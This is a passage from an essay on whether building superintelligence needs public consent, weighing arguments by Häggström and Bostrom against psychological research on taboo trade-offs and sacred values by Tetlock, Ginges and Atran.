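The first premise depends on evidence, and the argument would lose most of its force if scientists showed that the risk was tiny. But the risk doesn't have to be very high for the argument to hold. A passenger can refuse a 1% risk, and many AI researchers think the risk from superintelligence is higher than that.

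The second premise is plausible only because it includes the word "serious". Drivers and airlines expose bystanders to small risks without asking them. People accept this partly because the risks are tiny, nearly everyone benefits, and governments they can vote out make the rules. A company that believes its product has a 10% chance of killing everyone can't use the same defense.

It isn't obvious what would count as consent under the third premise. Häggström says requiring it from everyone would amount to a blanket prohibition, which he thinks may go too far. He asks for at least a solid majority of the world's population.

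But a majority can't normally consent for anyone else. If nine patients on a ward agree to an operation, the surgeon still may not operate on a tenth who hasn't agreed. Häggström's requirement is closer to democratic approval than to individual consent, which makes it more practical. Anyone who insists on individual consent in effect supports a permanent ban, because everyone would have to agree, including children too young to understand the question.

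The main objection is that refusing the technology also causes deaths. If a safe superintelligence would have cured heart disease, then patients who never agreed to forgo the cure would die because of a ban. Critics ask why one person's refusal to accept the risk should count for more than another person's wish to live.

Defenders of the argument can reply that exposing people to a danger is different from failing to rescue them. Suppose a doctor has a drug that would probably cure every disease in a town but has a one in ten chance of killing everyone who takes it. She may offer it to her patients but may not put it in the water supply. If she leaves the water alone, she hasn't killed the people who later die of their diseases.

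This reply is good but incomplete, since a government that bans superintelligence also stops other people from making the drug. A dying patient would have a very strong complaint if he could take the drug without endangering anyone else, but nobody can launch a superintelligence for volunteers only. Bostrom's comparison with surgery fails here because his heart patient accepts a risk to himself, whereas launching a superintelligence would put everyone else at risk too.

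The objection is right that waiting isn't neutral, since some people would die sooner because of a decision they opposed. That is a reason to prefer a vote, which either side could win, to a rule that lets one person block the technology for everyone.

Häggström also doubts that people want the trade Bostrom describes. He guesses that the average person would react with disbelief if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and wouldn't accept even 1%. Bostrom agrees that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they had left.

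Bostrom allows for this kind of caution in some of his models, but only modestly. A person with the level of caution he takes from health economics would refuse the coin toss. But the same person would accept a risk of about 93% to get 1,400 years instead of 40 if both spans were certain. Hardly anyone talks about their own life that way, so the model probably does not describe what people would agree to.

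A worldwide vote could satisfy someone who holds Häggström's version of the argument, provided the voters understood the risk. A payment negotiated by governments could not replace that vote, although the voters themselves might accept compensation. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence includes a similar requirement for "strong public buy-in".

### Objecting to a successor

Some people would object to a superintelligence that made every important scientific discovery and decision, even if it were safe, a large majority had approved it, and everyone lived for centuries in good health. They would think humanity had been wrong to hand its future to something else.

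None of the main demands for a halt is openly based on this view. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore's moral objection to superintelligence comes fairly close. Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to hold this view, since Bostrom notes that they suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to help people prepare for superintelligence.

Häggström mentions an opposite camp, the "AI successionists", who favor AI replacing the human race. They could share the view of what superintelligence would be held by people who object to a successor, and still disagree entirely with them about whether that is good.

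Safety tests can't answer this objection, because it applies even if the system is safe. A vote might not answer it either, because a majority can approve something immoral. Someone who holds this objection might change their mind if shown that the system would remain a tool and leave people to govern themselves, or if persuaded that a successor could carry on what matters about humanity. A company could also offer narrow AI systems that find new medicines without surpassing people at everything. That would provide some of the benefits without creating a successor.

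Parents also create successors, and we don't expect them to stay in charge forever. The likely reply is that children are human and belong to the same community. That explains why someone might care about the difference, but not why a dying person who doesn't care about it should have to give up a cure. A moral objection that many people don't share is a weaker basis for a worldwide ban than a danger that threatens everyone.

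### Taboo trade-offs

People can argue about all three grounds. Psychologists have also studied people who treat the offer of a trade as an insult.

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendent importance, so that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods. A sacred value needn't be religious. Paying for food is a routine trade-off between two ordinary goods. Selling a child is a taboo trade-off, because it puts a price on something sacred. Choosing which of two children to save is a tragic trade-off, because both sides are sacred.

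For their first experiment, the researchers recruited 127 students from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994, and classified 90 of them as libertarians, conservatives, liberals or socialists. The students judged five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. A measure of moral outrage based on their answers averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. The libertarians were barely annoyed by either kind, so a trade that is taboo in one group can seem normal in another.

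In the second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director named Robert. In some versions, he had to choose between a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny and spending the $1 million on other things the hospital needed. In others, he had one liver and two dying boys. The researchers also varied how long he thought about it and what he chose. Average outrage at his decision, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

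| Robert's decision | Made quickly | Made after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny, spends the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keeps the money, doesn't save Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves one boy instead of the other | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants wanted Robert to think hard about which child to save. But when the choice was between a child's life and money, they thought worse of him for hesitating, even if he then saved the child.

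*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) also reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. A company that defends the risk of superintelligence by pointing to its profits is offering a taboo trade of lives for money. Bostrom compares lives with lives, which makes the choice tragic, so his argument might get a calmer hearing, though this wouldn't make his estimates any more accurate.

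Tetlock also wanted to know whether such refusals are pure feeling or depend on beliefs about consequences. According to Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo*, he looked at why 90% of the people surveyed opposed markets for organs and adoption. Someone could ask opponents of superintelligence to suppose that it was safe and everyone had consented. A person who still said no would probably be objecting to a successor or protecting a sacred value.

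### When a better offer makes things worse

Tetlock's participants had little at stake. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports a survey of people in the middle of a real conflict: 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

All the participants in the study opposed the compromises, but only some rejected any trade over the issue, however much it would benefit their people. The researchers call this group moral absolutists. In the study, 46% of the settlers were absolutists about land, 54% of the students were absolutists about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return, and roughly 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right to return.

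The researchers randomly gave each participant one of three imaginary peace deals. In one experiment, the settlers' deals were:

- Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees.
- Israel does the same, and the United States pays it $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- Israel does the same, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

The third deal adds almost nothing practical, because Israel wouldn't have to absorb any refugees under the first one either.

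Money and other material benefits made the deals more acceptable to people who weren't absolutists, but increased anger and support for violent opposition among absolutists. A symbolic concession from the other side roughly halved the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust, and cut the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers to a quarter. The concessions didn't seem to make participants more confident that the deals would work, so optimism probably doesn't explain the change.

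These surveys asked about imaginary deals, and people might behave differently if a government offered a real one. But the samples are considerably better than groups of American students. Scott Atran and Robert Axelrod make the same point in *Reframing Sacred Values*. They also interviewed leaders on both sides to compare the leaders' views with the public's.

Material offers can also backfire when the sacred value is the right to a technology, rather than land or religion. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran's report that this happened with Iranians over their country's right to nuclear capability. A government could come to see building superintelligence in the same way, and offering it material incentives to stop might then make a treaty harder to reach.

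### Whether refusing superintelligence is a sacred value

Tetlock, Ginges and their colleagues showed how some people respond to offers involving organs, children or Jerusalem. They did not ask about AI in these experiments, so it would be a mistake to infer from the results how campaigners against superintelligence think.

Turning down money is poor evidence that someone holds a sacred value. A person who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has an ordinary reason to refuse a billion dollars, because they wouldn't live to spend it. In the study by Ginges and colleagues, absolutists became angrier when the offer improved. That is better evidence, because someone who was only weighing gains and losses would at worst be indifferent to the improvement.

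Researchers could test this by randomly assigning opponents of superintelligence to hear one of several offers. One group might hear that a company wants to go ahead, and another that it would also pay everyone a yearly income. A third might hear that its chief executive would first admit publicly that the work could kill everyone. Guido Reichstadter's demands during his hunger strike included a similar admission. A fourth group should hear that independent scientists had shown the system to be safe. If that offer won people over and the money did not, their refusal would look like a judgment about danger.

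Campaigners' public statements wouldn't settle the matter either. PauseAI's leaders think a movement needs one clear demand, so a campaigner may have tactical reasons to sound more absolute than they are. Tetlock and colleagues caution that a community may call a value infinite while its members' choices contradict this. Even among the settlers, many of whom would have had to leave their homes, more than half did not rule out giving up land under extreme circumstances.
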